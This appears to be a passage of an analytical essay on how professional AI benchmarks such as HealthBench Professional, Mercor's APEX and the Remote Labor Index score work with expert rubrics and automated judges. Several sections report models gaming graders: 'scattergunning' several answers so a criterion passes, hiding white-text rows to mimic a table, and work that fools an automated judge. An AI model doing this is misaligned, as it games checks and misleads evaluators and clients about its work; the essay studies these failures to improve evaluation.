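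Comparing a raw score with a length-adjusted one can exaggerate a lead. Cruz and Rey-Blanco report that MDIA, their company's medical assistant, beat ChatGPT for Clinicians by 62.7 to 59.0. The scoring formula they give has no length adjustment, but the 59.0 is an adjusted score. MDIA's responses are usually meant to be 2,000 to 3,000 characters long. If they averaged 3,000, the adjustment would take off 2.9 points and reduce the lead from 3.7 points to 0.8.

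They also found that the score depends on how much of the conversation the tested system receives. The user asks a follow-up question in 115 of the 525 conversations, but the standard test software passed on only the last message. When their assistant received the whole conversation, its score rose by 5.0 points with one grader and 6.3 with another. The physicians wrote the rubrics for the whole conversation, so the lower scores mostly reflected missing information.

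### Do the criteria match clinical guidelines?

Physicians writing rubrics can present personal habits as medical standards. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a lung cancer benchmark, calls manually written rubrics subjective and derives its own from a clinical guideline. An AI agent searches the guideline and related evidence and turns what it finds into criteria.

For HealthBench Professional, the concern seems less serious than it sounds. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compared 1,135 of the benchmark's criteria with guidelines. After excluding 150 criteria on non-medical matters such as formatting, it found that a guideline passage supported 881 of the remaining 985 (89%). Guidelines contradicted 28 (about 3%), and most of the others had no relevant passage. An AI model did much of the matching, with manual checks, and the paper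 allows for an error rate of up to 3%.

A guideline can show that a statement is sound advice in general, but not that this patient's doctor needed to hear it or that it deserves 7 points. Chen and colleagues' approach is also less useful for questions that guidelines don't cover, which are often the ones on which a physician most wants a second opinion.

### Weights, thresholds and vetoes

HealthBench's rubrics assign points to each criterion without giving a reason for the number. It isn't clear why doubling a dose of warfarin loses 8 points rather than 10, or why avoiding that mistake should matter about as much as a correct sentence on antibiotics. But better weights wouldn't fix the example of the bleeding patient, because the score is a sum, and enough minor points can outweigh a fatal mistake. The long response would score below the short one only if leaving out the call for help lost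 more than 23 points, and the scale stops at 10.

*ClinConsensus* adds a minimum to the sum. All 30 criteria count equally, and a response that meets fewer than ten scores zero. A response that meets s criteria, where s is at least ten, scores (s − 9) / 21, so meeting ten gives about 5% and meeting 20 about 52%. The minimum stops a model from accumulating credit through many responses that each meet only a few criteria.

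HealthBench set the minimum at ten because physicians' own answers averaged roughly that. But their median was nine, so at least half of those answers would have scored zero. That would be a strange result for a test of clinical competence, but HealthBench says the minimum describes coverage and is not a safety threshold.

Their main finding is that eleven models met 39.6% to 52.1% of the criteria on average but scored only 17.8% to 32.9% under the new formula. The formula alone can produce a gap of that size, 19 to 22 points. A model that met exactly 15 criteria every time would score 50% by the ordinary average and 29% by the formula, even though no response fell below the minimum.

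The minimum also doesn't prevent dangerous omissions, because a response can leave out the emergency referral and still reach the minimum by meeting ten less important criteria. The makers acknowledge that equal weights ignore how serious an error is, and they leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

Averaging over conversations can hide failures in a similar way. *Cura 1T* (2026) describes a round of training meant to stop a medical model from leaving out required points. The model's average on HealthBench Professional rose from 50.3 to 60.1, but on a subset of cases that got worse, the score fell by 25 points. The corresponding fall on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 especially difficult conversations, was 51 points. The developers discarded that version, although the average alone would have favored keeping it. Some cases will get worse by chance after any training, so looking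 only at those overstates the damage.

Chen and colleagues' benchmark deals with dangerous mistakes more directly by failing the whole item for a critical safety error, however complete the rest of the response is. If the missing call for help counted as critical, the long response about the bleeding patient would get zero instead of 60%. Zero would be closer to the gold measure, since a clinician could not safely rely on that response, no matter how many laboratory tests it listed.

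The drawback is that a single wrong verdict can now erase a good response's score, so the grader has to be much more reliable on the critical criteria than on the rest. Even physicians may not be reliable enough on those criteria. In Borgohain and Mariathas's data, physicians disagreed on 25.8% of the cases about emergency referrals, more often than average.

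## Expert checklists for finance, consulting and law: Mercor's APEX

In Mercor's benchmarks, as in HealthBench, professionals write the grading criteria and a model checks each response against them. Mercor's first benchmark, APEX-v1, came out in September 2025 and gives partial credit. APEX-Agents, released in January 2026, gives credit only for work that meets every criterion.

### APEX-v1: one prompt with the documents attached

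The first version of APEX had 200 cases, 50 each for investment bankers, management consultants, lawyers at large firms and primary care physicians. APEX-v1-extended has 400. Bencheck and colleagues chose the experts through an interview and a paid test in writing prompts and rubrics. The experts based each prompt on their own work and supplied the source documents. Software converts the documents to text and adds it to the prompt. The model then answers in a single response, without tools.

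In the banking task about the distributor of heating and cooling supplies, an investment firm wants to know its returns under two scenarios for selling the company. The prompt raises payroll growth from 5% to 7% a year, then specifies how to divide the profits, how to define the value created and how to round. The rubric's ten criteria cover five figures per scenario. These criteria aren't fully independent, because a model that omits the payroll change will get the company's earnings wrong, and probably most of the ten figures too.

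The extended version cut the rubrics from an average of 29 criteria to about 15, partly by dropping excess ones. It also replaced a panel of model judges with Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Bencheck and colleagues say quality stayed high, but they don't report how often Gemini's grades match those of human graders.

GPT-5 led in November 2025, meeting 67.0% of the criteria on average. The best scores by job ranged from 63.0% in banking to 77.9% in law. By late September 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page listed Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 first at 75.6%, with four other models within 2.5 points.

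### How an APEX-Agents task is made, attempted and scored

APEX-Agents replaces the attached documents with a simulated workplace, which Mercor calls a world. To build one, a team of experts took roles such as partner and associate and spent five to ten days carrying out an invented project, while another expert played the customer. In one world, consultants plan a wellness company's expansion abroad. The agent works with the emails, research, spreadsheets and slides that the experts produced. The 33 worlds have 166 files on average and nine applications, including mail, chat and spreadsheets.

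The experts then wrote 480 tasks, 160 each for investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. One short task is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio, using the share price from a valuation model and the earnings per share from accounts of a given date. For each task, an expert wrote a correct answer and a rubric of one to ten criteria, then graded the answer against the rubric to make sure they matched.

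An agent attempting this task has to find the right spreadsheet and accounts, take a number from each account, divide and round. It repeatedly chooses a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, for up to 250 steps. It can't ask for clarification, and it has to finish by submitting an answer.

A helper model then selects what to grade, which may be the agent's message or a file it changed. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, grades each criterion separately. It is given a log of the agent's changes but not the agent's steps, so the right number passes even if the agent reached it by a wrong method. A run passes only if it meets every criterion. Vidgen and colleagues justify this rule by limiting the rubrics to elements needed to complete the task.

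In the original study, each agent attempted every task eight times. The headline score, Pass@1, is the average share of those runs that passed.

### Checking the tasks and the judge

Other experts did 96 of the 480 tasks from scratch, both to time the work and to check that the tasks were possible and the rubrics fair. The team found minor problems in about a tenth of the 96 and applied the corrections to the rest of the dataset.

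Vidgen and colleagues don't say how many of the 96 tasks the experts would have passed under the rubrics, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores. Mercor has since tested people on a sister benchmark, APEX-Accounting. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) gave 12 junior accountants simplified versions of its tasks. They scored about 37% on average, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and took under ten minutes each time. Mercor lists Opus 5 at only 54.5% on the full benchmark, so the simplified tasks were much easier. The study covers just four tasks, but it suggests that professionals can score far below 100% on rubrics like these under test conditions.

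Experts checked the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, by grading outputs from three models on 60 tasks without seeing its grades. The judge agreed with them on 736 of the 747 criteria, or 98.5%. It wrongly rejected 4 of the 212 criteria that the experts had marked as met and wrongly accepted 7 of the other 535. A judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts on 72% of the criteria. Many of the criteria concern a specific number or fact, which probably makes them easier to grade than HealthBench's consensus criteria.

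Gemini 3 Flash, the judge, was also the highest-scoring model on the first leaderboard, so it might favor its own work. It wrongly accepted one of the 84 criteria that the experts had graded for its own outputs. That is reassuring, but the sample is too small to rule out a slight bias.

The 98.5% figure shows that the judge and the experts apply the criteria in the same way, but not that a client could use work that meets them. By July 2026, Mercor had found models meeting criteria without committing to an answer.

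### Passing by giving several answers

In *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) use the term "scattergunning" for when a model gives several answers although the files determine a single correct one. Suppose a banker asks for a company's value based on comparable deals, and the model doesn't know whether the firm uses the mean or the median. It would be right half the time if it picked one at random, but it passes every time if it reports both, because the criterion only checks that the correct value appears. The banker then still has to work out which value to use.

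Mercor removed or withheld the scores of models that did this, and in September it released version 1.1. Its experts audited the tasks three times and kept 240, 80 for each job. They made sure each task had one correct answer, often by adding the firm's preferred method to an email or another file. The system prompt now warns agents against scattergunning, and a new judge, based on DeepSeek V4 Flash, gives no credit for a criterion when the agent hedges on it. Even with the warning, some older models lost over 20% on Pass@1 under the new judge, though newer ones generally lost nothing.

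The change brings the score closer to the gold measure, but it has drawbacks. On a test set of 354 criteria, the share of met criteria that the judge wrongly rejected rose from 5.3% to 8.0%, and one such mistake fails the whole task. Hedges are also hard to tell from harmless side notes, and the new judge was more accurate than the average of three human graders. A client may also want to hear about a real ambiguity. Bennett and colleagues accept that giving several answers can be right when information is missing, so they had to make sure none was missing.

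### From 24% to 82%, on a changed benchmark

Gemini 3 Flash had the top score at release, 24.0%, but its lead over GPT-5.2, at 23.0%, was not significant. Brand and Burnham put Opus 4.6 at 30% in February. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* page lists the highest overall score since then, 82.4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* lists the current scaffold as "Loop (truncated tools)". The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the benchmark, and its *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* shows Alibaba's Qwen4 Max in the lead.

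| Date | Version | Model | Pass@1 | Who ran it | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Original, 480 tasks | Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | Mercor | ReAct loop; the agent manages its own set of tools |
| February 2026 | Original | Opus 4.6 | 30% | Mercor | ReAct loop, 79 tools |
| September 8, 2026 | 1.1, 240 tasks | Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | Mercor | Loop (truncated tools) |
| Late September 2026 | 1.1 | Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% | Mercor | Loop (truncated tools) |
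| October 2026 | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | Mercor | Loop (truncated tools) |
| November 2026 | APEX-Agents-AA | Qwen4 Max | 59.1% | Artificial Analysis | Not stated |

The jump between February and September partly reflects changes to the benchmark. Version 1.1 has different tasks, a new judge and more reliable tools, and Bennett and colleagues say the clearer tasks raised scores overall. The rise from 68.6% to 82.4% within version 1.1 is better evidence of progress by the models. The error margins of 4.9 and 4.3 points are too small to account for it.

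Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, a later copy of the leaderboard, lists only the best models for each job, with 95.3% in consulting, 86.9% in banking and 76.7% in law. Mercor doesn't label these figures, and says on the same page that it ranks models mainly by mean score, the average share of criteria met. The figures may therefore not be comparable with those in the table.

Pass@1 also doesn't show how much an agent's results vary from one run to the next, which matters to a client who orders one memo and can't easily check it. In January, GPT-5.2 passed 40.0% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but no agent passed more than 13.4% of them in all eight. On version 1.1, GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, passing 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts.

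### How close the tasks are to the job

The cluttered file systems are the most realistic part of the benchmark. An agent has to notice that a method or preference matters and then look for it, which is mostly unnecessary in GDPval because its prompts are complete. The version 1.1 results suggest that this is a real skill. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the emails and other messages in 93.1% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 did so in only about 15%, although the system prompt stated that useful information might be there. Kimi K3's pass rate was 29.7% higher in the runs where it searched.

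The scores are harder to interpret because Mercor's experts could try the original tasks on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro while writing them, and revise them to be harder. Brand and Burnham say it's unclear how far this moved the tasks away from ordinary work. A score of 24% therefore did not mean that AI could do 24% of an analyst's tasks. The method may also have affected the ranking. The three models used for the revisions all scored between 18.3% and 18.4%, behind Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which the experts had not used. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 and may simply be better, but Gemini 3 Flash is a smaller model than Gemini 3 Pro, and one would normally expect it to score lower.

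Agents have no web access, which keeps the results repeatable but makes legal research easier in one respect, because the relevant law is always in the world's files. A lawyer has to search legislation and case law for it and check that it is still in force. Legal research is the most common type of law task, at 47 of 160.

Most of the required answers are also short. In 422 of the original 480 tasks, the agent only has to write a message, and the models' final answers averaged between 166 and 472 tokens, at most a few paragraphs. A short answer can take a lot of work, since a single figure may require many changes to a financial model. But Foody, Vidgen and Nitski (2026) asked in *Introducing APEX-Agents* whether agents can deliver "client-ready work", which usually means a document. Consultants in Mercor's survey of 227 professionals spent 15.1% of their core working time preparing and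 giving presentations, but only six of the 480 tasks require the agent to create or edit a presentation.

The leading agents scored five to seven points lower when they had to produce a file. Results on a harder test of documents suggest that the gap could be much larger. Harvey LAB, a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, requires agents to write memos, contracts and filings and, like APEX, grades them with expert rubrics. Gemini 3.7 Flash scores 9.3% on Mercor's *Harvey LAB* leaderboard, compared with 67.8% on APEX-Agents 1.1. Document writing may explain only part of the difference, because the benchmarks also differ in other ways and the APEX-Agents score includes banking and consulting.

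Because the agent works from a single prompt, the benchmark also leaves out professionals' dealings with other people. Those surveyed spent 28% of their time on communication and meetings, compared with 47% on core activities. An expert played the customer while the team built each world, but no customer responds to the agent.

Apart from the hardening and the clutter, these choices probably make the tasks easier than the job. The scaffold may have made them harder. Brand and Burnham suspect that the original set of 79 tools led to scores that understate what models can do. Many of the tools only wrap standard Python libraries that the models already know how to use, and the agent had to add tools to its working set before using them. Agents added a tool about 200,000 times, or between six and seven times per run, which fits this suspicion. *Is Bash All You Need?* provides more direct support,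 since it found that models scored higher on APEX-Agents whenever they had a command line.

### Mercor sells expert-made data to AI developers

Mercor offers over 50,000 expert-written tasks for license and sells custom evaluations. The likely buyers of its data are the developers whose models it ranks. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion to help train and test AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

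This interest could affect the benchmark. Hard tasks and low scores can help Mercor sell expert data by suggesting that models need more of it. Mercor may prefer jobs for which it already has experts to offer clients. If a developer buys similar tasks for training, its model could improve more on APEX than in real work, which would make the data look more valuable than it is. Mercor also decides which scores to publish, and it removed those of the scattergunning models. None of this shows that Mercor has biased a result, and it disclosed the scattergunning problem itself, even though this cast doubt on its leaderboard.

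Outsiders can check some of these concerns because Mercor has released its *APEX-Agents 1.1* dataset, which contains all 240 tasks with their files, rubrics and correct answers. It is available to anyone who accepts its conditions, which forbid training on it. A lawyer can read a rubric and object to it, and a researcher can look for requirements that no criterion covers, as Hua and colleagues did for APEX-SWE. Others can rerun the tasks with a different scaffold or judge, as Artificial Analysis has done with its own version. The release doesn't show which tasks the experts discarded, how much harder they made the rest, or what data a developer bought.

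APEX-v1-extended is much less open. Its 400 scored cases are private, which protects them from being used in training but means outsiders have to trust Mercor's grades. Mercor (2025) released 100 other cases for anyone to study or train on. Scores on these are only a rough guide to scores on the private cases. GPT-5 scored about the same on both sets, but GPT-5.1 scored 59.4% on the private cases and 48.2% on the public ones.

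## Experiments that compare graders: rubric detail and automated judges

Anyone can rerun Mercor's APEX-Agents tasks with a different judge, and the scores may change even if the agents' work doesn't. To measure how much a score depends on the grader, researchers have the same work graded in different ways, for example with a longer rubric or by a model instead of an expert. Most of these experiments measure how closely two graders agree, and very few test whether either grader agrees with a client.

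### Do specific criteria help a model pick the better answer?

Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, tested this on HealthBench questions. They paired a good answer to each question, written by a physician for HealthBench, with a bad one, which a model wrote while following rubrics for other, randomly chosen questions. Qwen models of several sizes then acted as judges and scored both answers. A judge was right if it gave the physician's answer the higher score.

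The judges used rubrics at three levels of detail, or no rubric. The least detailed rubric had the same five criteria for every question, including accuracy and completeness. A more detailed one drew on 37 criteria that many questions share. The most detailed was the physicians' own rubric for each question. Judges without a rubric gave each answer a single overall score.

Judges given the question's own rubric consistently did best, and judges given the 37 shared criteria did better than those given no rubric. The shared criteria, which are coarser, led to many ties because judges marked them as met for both answers.

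This test favors specific criteria, because an answer written to satisfy another question's rubric will probably fail to address the question being graded, and a specific rubric checks for that. Clients more often have to choose between two answers that both address their question, and specific criteria may help less there.

In the same data, a rubric can rank the better answer higher and still give it a low score. When a model judge applied the physicians' rubrics to 300 of the physician-written answers, the answers earned an average of 37% of the available points.

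Dhole and Agichtein also changed who wrote the rubrics. A Qwen model wrote new ones for the 300 questions, and the judge graded the same physician-written answers again. The average score was −3.5% with rubrics the model wrote from instructions alone. It was 40.8%, close to the original 37%, when the model had first seen physicians' rubrics for similar questions. These last scores matched the originals less well on individual questions, with a Spearman correlation of only 0.545, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

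One of the published rubrics suggests why the first average was negative. The question comes from a woman in labor at a rural health post that can't do surgery. Five criteria in the model's rubric award a total of 17 points for good actions, such as recommending a transfer to a better-equipped facility. Five more deduct a total of 17 points, but the model worded these as good behavior too. For example, one deducts 5 points if the answer *avoids* suggesting that she manage complications without professional care. An answer that does everything right meets all ten criteria and scores 17 − 17 = 0.

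### What a rubric adds for a financial model

Most professional deliverables are longer than conversations about health. In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had professionals and AI agents build complete financial models in Excel, for example to assess the purchase of the games company Electronic Arts with borrowed money. People graded ten of the 25 tasks, which had taken the professionals 18.3 hours each on average. Grading took over two and a half hours per task, so the researchers also tried Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge.

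With only a general description of what each range of scores from 0 to 100 meant, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.204 with the human graders' scores. With the expert-written rubric, the correlation rose to 0.627. Squaring these figures shows that the two sets of scores shared about 4% of their variation without the rubric and 39% with it.

Part of this gain comes from the experiment's design. The human graders used the same rubric, so a judge that follows it will tend to agree with them even if the rubric misses what a client needs. The general description was also a weak baseline because someone without financial expertise wrote it. A finance professional might have written a short prompt that worked much better.

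A fairer test would be to ask experts for an overall verdict without a rubric, then check which judge came closer to it. Krumdick and colleagues did something like the first step, because their graders' reviews also show whether each workbook was worth repairing or would have to be rebuilt from scratch.

| Who built the workbooks | Average rubric score from human graders | Workbooks to rebuild, out of 10 |
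|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 77.2% | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 6 |

The rubric scores put the three in the same order as the rebuild counts, but they are a poor guide to the size of the differences. GPT-5.4 scores six points below the human experts and nine points above Opus 4.6. Yet six of Opus 4.6's workbooks need rebuilding, compared with two of GPT-5.4's and one of the experts'. A bank deciding whether to use Opus 4.6 would learn more from its six unusable workbooks than from its rubric score of 61.8%.

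This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing rubric totals with an expert's overall verdict on the same work. The evidence is limited because it covers only 30 workbooks, and the people who gave the verdicts had just filled in the rubric. In addition, a finance expert graded the human experts' work, while trained data annotators graded the agents' work under an analyst's supervision.

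### Met, partly met or not met

Rubric designers also have to decide how many verdicts a grader can choose from on each criterion. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared scales with two and three verdicts in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*. They collected 303 reports from three "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long answers to open questions. Nine people marked the reports against 2,593 criteria, and three AI models did the same.

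When graders could mark a criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, macro-F1 between the model and human graders ranged from 0.53 to 0.57. When the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", it rose to between 0.72 and 0.76. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell reports apart.

The gain of nearly 20 points is partly due to chance agreement being more likely with fewer verdicts. If the verdicts are equally common, random guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 0.33 with three verdicts and 0.50 with two. The average with three verdicts, about 0.55, is therefore 32% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement, while the average with two, about 0.73, is 46% of the way. Two verdicts still score higher, but by less than the raw figures suggest. No grader in this comparison worked with only two options, and people who can't choose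 "partially satisfied" might not reject every borderline case.

The change also lowered every agent's score without affecting the order. Google's agent fell from 67.7% to 61.5%, OpenAI's from 66.4% to 59.7% and Perplexity's from 56.6% to 48.7%. A claim such as "the best agent meets two thirds of the criteria" therefore depends on how the graders treated partial success.

The wording of the criteria also mattered. Adding a few short examples to a criterion, such as the name of a relevant study or policy, raised macro-F1 by 1 to 3 points with two verdicts. Having a language model expand the criteria with its own qualifiers and examples lowered it by around 20 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56, which is barely better than guessing. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the longer versions changed the meaning of the criteria, so the judge and the human graders were no longer assessing the same thing.

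### Do models apply a rubric as well as experts do?

A model can apply a rubric about as consistently as a second expert when the criteria are clear and there are only two possible verdicts. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 101 tasks from a benchmark of legal and financial questions. Two experts and three models graded answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 against each task's rubric.

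The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa between the two experts was 0.589. The models' average kappa with the experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. On macro-F1, the experts' agreement with each other (0.813) was slightly higher than any model's agreement with them (0.802 for GPT-4.1). The researchers chose o4-mini as their judge because it was cheaper and about as good.

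A kappa of 0.589 means that the experts' agreement was 59% of the way from chance to perfect. HealthBench's physicians got a little over a third of the way. The difference may come from the criteria, since the physicians applied general statements to many conversations, whereas Akyürek and colleagues told their rubric writers to make each criterion objective and limit it to a single point. But the subjects and graders also differ, so this is only a guess.

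An automated judge that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other can still be improved. Suppose two experts each give the right verdict 85% of the time and make independent errors. They agree in 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of cases, while a judge that is always right agrees with each of them in 85%. A judge that agrees with each expert in only 74.5% of cases is therefore about as error-prone as a single expert.

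In a separate check, independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. This is good evidence that the criteria are individually reasonable. It doesn't show that adding up their points would favor the same answer an expert would pick as the more useful of two, and the study didn't include such choices.

### A 90% average can mean 35% complete passes

Even if every verdict on every criterion is right, the score depends on how the benchmark combines them. Take a rubric with ten criteria, each of which a model meets 90% of the time, independently of the others. Its average score is 90%. The chance that a deliverable meets all ten is

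0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

So the same work scores 90% under the averaging rule of APEX-v1-extended and 35% under the all-or-nothing rule of APEX-Agents. The gap grows with the length of the rubric. The model would pass 66% of the time with four criteria, but only 21% with 15. An expert who splits one criterion into three narrower ones can therefore lower the all-or-nothing score without changing what the client wants.

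Criteria are rarely independent, however. If ten figures in a spreadsheet all depend on the same growth rate, a model that gets that rate right 90% of the time will average 90% and pass all ten criteria 90% of the time. A model that always misses exactly one of the ten criteria also averages 90% but never passes them all. Because a 90% average on ten criteria is compatible with any complete-pass rate from 0% to 90%, a benchmark should publish both figures.

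All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies a judge's mistakes. Mercor's newest APEX-Agents judge wrongly rejected 8% of met criteria on a test set. If it made this mistake at the same rate on every task, independently for each criterion, flawless work would pass only 72% of tasks with four criteria (0.92⁴). It would lose only 8 points if each task were scored by the share of criteria met. Gemini 4 Argon has scored 82.4% under all-or-nothing scoring, so if the tasks still average about four criteria, the judge must either make fewer mistakes on them than on the test set or make mistakes that cluster in the same tasks.

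Some benchmarks combine the two rules. Sharma and colleagues label each criterion as mandatory or optional, and they point out that a score of 60% could mean either a dangerous gap or a sound report without polish. A benchmark could require all the mandatory criteria and average the rest. Krumdick and colleagues' buyout rubric gives a workbook zero if it uses the wrong company filing or financial year, and otherwise deducts more points for errors that would take more work to fix. Weighting errors by repair work ties the score to something the client would notice, unlike HealthBench's unexplained point values. Graders still have to estimate the repair work correctly, and some of the agents' faults were well hidden. One agent used about 88 hidden rows, with text in white, to imitate a table that Excel can produce with a single built-in function.

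### GDPval's automated grader

GDPval doesn't use rubrics for its headline score, so its automated grader chooses between two whole deliverables, as the experts do. Patwardhan and colleagues built the grader on GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

The five-point gap looks small, but it understates the difference in accuracy. If one deliverable in each pair really is better, nobody calls a tie and errors are independent, the experts' agreement implies that each of them is right about 82.2% of the time. Let a be that 82.2% and g the chance that the grader is right. The grader agrees with an expert when both are right or both are wrong:

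a × g + (1 − a) × (1 − g) = 0.657, which gives g ≈ 74%.

On these assumptions the grader is wrong 26% of the time, compared with 18% for an expert, so it makes over 40% more errors.

These percentages are only illustrative because the real experts could call ties. A tie against a win counts as half agreement, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would score 50% when the expert chose a winner and 100% when the expert also called a tie. If experts call ties in 14% of comparisons, that grader would reach 57% agreement without looking at the files. The independence assumption may also fail. If an attractive layout leads two experts to the same wrong choice, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are.

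The grader also makes errors that don't average out. It agreed with experts less often on the output of OpenAI's stronger models than its agreement on other models would suggest. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier findings that language models tend to favor their own writing. Experts also agree less with each other about strong models, because those comparisons are closer, but the gap between the grader's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other was smallest on models from other companies.

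Missing fonts may also bias the comparison against the human professionals. Some of them used fonts that the grader's computer lacks, so their files can look different there than they would to a client. Any resulting damage would favor every model.

The grader can't inspect some deliverables at all. It has no internet access, can run only Python and handles non-speech audio badly. OpenAI therefore marks 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable, including three in software development. The 65.7% figure excludes all 12, so it describes the grader's performance on tasks whose files it can at least open and run.

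### The Remote Labor Index's judge overrated the newest models

Inspecting the work properly is a much bigger problem for the Remote Labor Index, where many deliverables are videos or 3D models. The Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to judge the work. It opens the freelancer's and the AI's files in real applications, examines them as a client would, and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work.

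The judge uses a single acceptance threshold, calibrated on four older agents: Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of the four agents' deliverables in total, and the threshold was adjusted until the judge accepted about the same share. The judge then graded work from two newer models, which were not used in the calibration, with the same threshold.

The numbers of projects in the table follow from the percentages and the set of 240 projects.

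| Agent | Humans accept | Judge accepts | Smallest possible number of wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older agents together | 3.3% (32 of 960) | About 3% | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 of 240) | 17.9% (43) | 28 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 of 240) | 18.8% (45) | 25 |

The last column assumes that the judge accepted every deliverable that the humans accepted. Even under this assumption, which favors the judge, at least 28 of its 43 acceptances for GPT-5.5 and 25 of its 45 for Opus 4.8 were wrong. The judge accepted nearly three times as many deliverables as the humans did for GPT-5.5, and more than twice as many for Opus 4.8. These ratios stayed about the same when the makers tried other reasonable thresholds.

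The match on the older agents didn't test the judge, because the makers had chosen the threshold to produce it. Only the totals were matched, and a judge could accept 32 deliverables, all different from the 32 that the humans accepted, and still have a rate of 3.3%. Showing that the judge worked on the older agents would require data on how often it accepted the same projects as the humans, which the update doesn't include.

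GPT-5.5's bathroom design, which paired an attractive generated picture with a crude 3D model, suggests what went wrong. To notice the mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program, move around it and compare its shape with the picture. Current agents are weak at operating such software, so an automated judge has the same weakness as the agents it grades.

This could also explain why the error appeared only with the newer models. The threshold suited the bad work of earlier agents, which often delivered corrupt files or eight-second videos that a judge can reject without any skill in 3D design. As agents stop making obvious mistakes, more of the remaining faults can be found only by skilled inspection.

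The explanation is plausible, but the Center for AI Safety didn't test it, and one faked picture can't account for 28 wrong acceptances. Sorting the wrong acceptances by project type would test the explanation. If it is right, the judge should overrate 3D models and architecture far more than reports and data analysis, whose contents it can read directly.

The judge did rank the agents well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 between its ranking and the human one. That can mean a nearly perfect match, since swapping two neighbours in a list of five gives exactly 0.90, but the update doesn't give the number of models compared. The older agents are only one to four projects apart in the human results, so their order was uncertain anyway.

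From this, the Center for AI Safety concludes that an automated judge is useful for tracking relative progress. That holds for which model is better, but not for how fast models are improving, which the judge greatly overstated. By its count, the two newer models together succeeded about six times as often as the four older agents, compared with about 2.2 times by the human count.

The judge could still save evaluators work. People could have removed every wrong acceptance with less than a fifth of the effort by rechecking only the 43 GPT-5.5 deliverables that the judge accepted, rather than all 240. They would also have to check a sample of its rejections, because good work it rejected would otherwise go uncounted.

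### Judges can agree with each other without agreeing with people

When no human grades are available, researchers sometimes run several automated judges and treat their agreement as a sign of quality. If the judges disagree, the researchers might blame unclear criteria and rewrite them. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether rewriting the criteria brings the judges' grades closer to human grades.

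Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google served as judges. They first graded a small part of each dataset, which showed the criteria they disagreed on most. Claude Opus 5.5 read the disputed cases and the judges' reasons, then rewrote those criteria. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other criteria, chosen at random, in the same way. The judges then graded the rest of the data with each version of the criteria, in nearly 130,000 requests in total. No human grades were used to choose or edit the criteria, and the researchers fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests in advance.

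On SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by experts, rewriting the disputed criteria made the judges agree more with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, rose by 0.069 from 0.577. Rewriting random criteria had little effect, so choosing the disputed ones helped. But the judges did not agree more with the experts. Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings match, changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021).

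On HealthBench data, rewriting the criteria did not make the judges agree with each other more. Their macro-F1 against the physicians fell by 0.023, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. A set of rated chatbot conversations showed no clear change in either kind of agreement. Only the news summaries therefore support the finding that agreement among judges can rise without any benefit. The HealthBench result is also a weak test of rewriting, because the procedure changed only five of the 34 general criteria.

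For example, five judges might disagree about whether a summary is "coherent", so an editor changes the criterion to "each sentence follows from the one before". The judges can now apply the same test and agree. But if the experts used "coherent" to mean that the summary has a clear main point, the new criterion doesn't test for what they meant.

In a further condition, Opus 5.5 rewrote every criterion without information about disagreements and was instructed not to add new requirements. Agreement with people didn't change detectably on any dataset, whereas rewriting by a model did harm in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues. That harm may therefore have come from what the model added to the criteria rather than from having a model write them.

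Another approach is to remove disputed criteria instead of clarifying them. Han and Kim's method, CalibratedRubric, drops criteria on which judges disagree, and it raised agreement with human verdicts on the JudgmentBench dataset. Removing a criterion avoids the risk of giving it the wrong meaning. But the disputed criteria may be the ones that require professional judgement, and a rubric without them could be reliable mainly because its remaining criteria are easier to grade.

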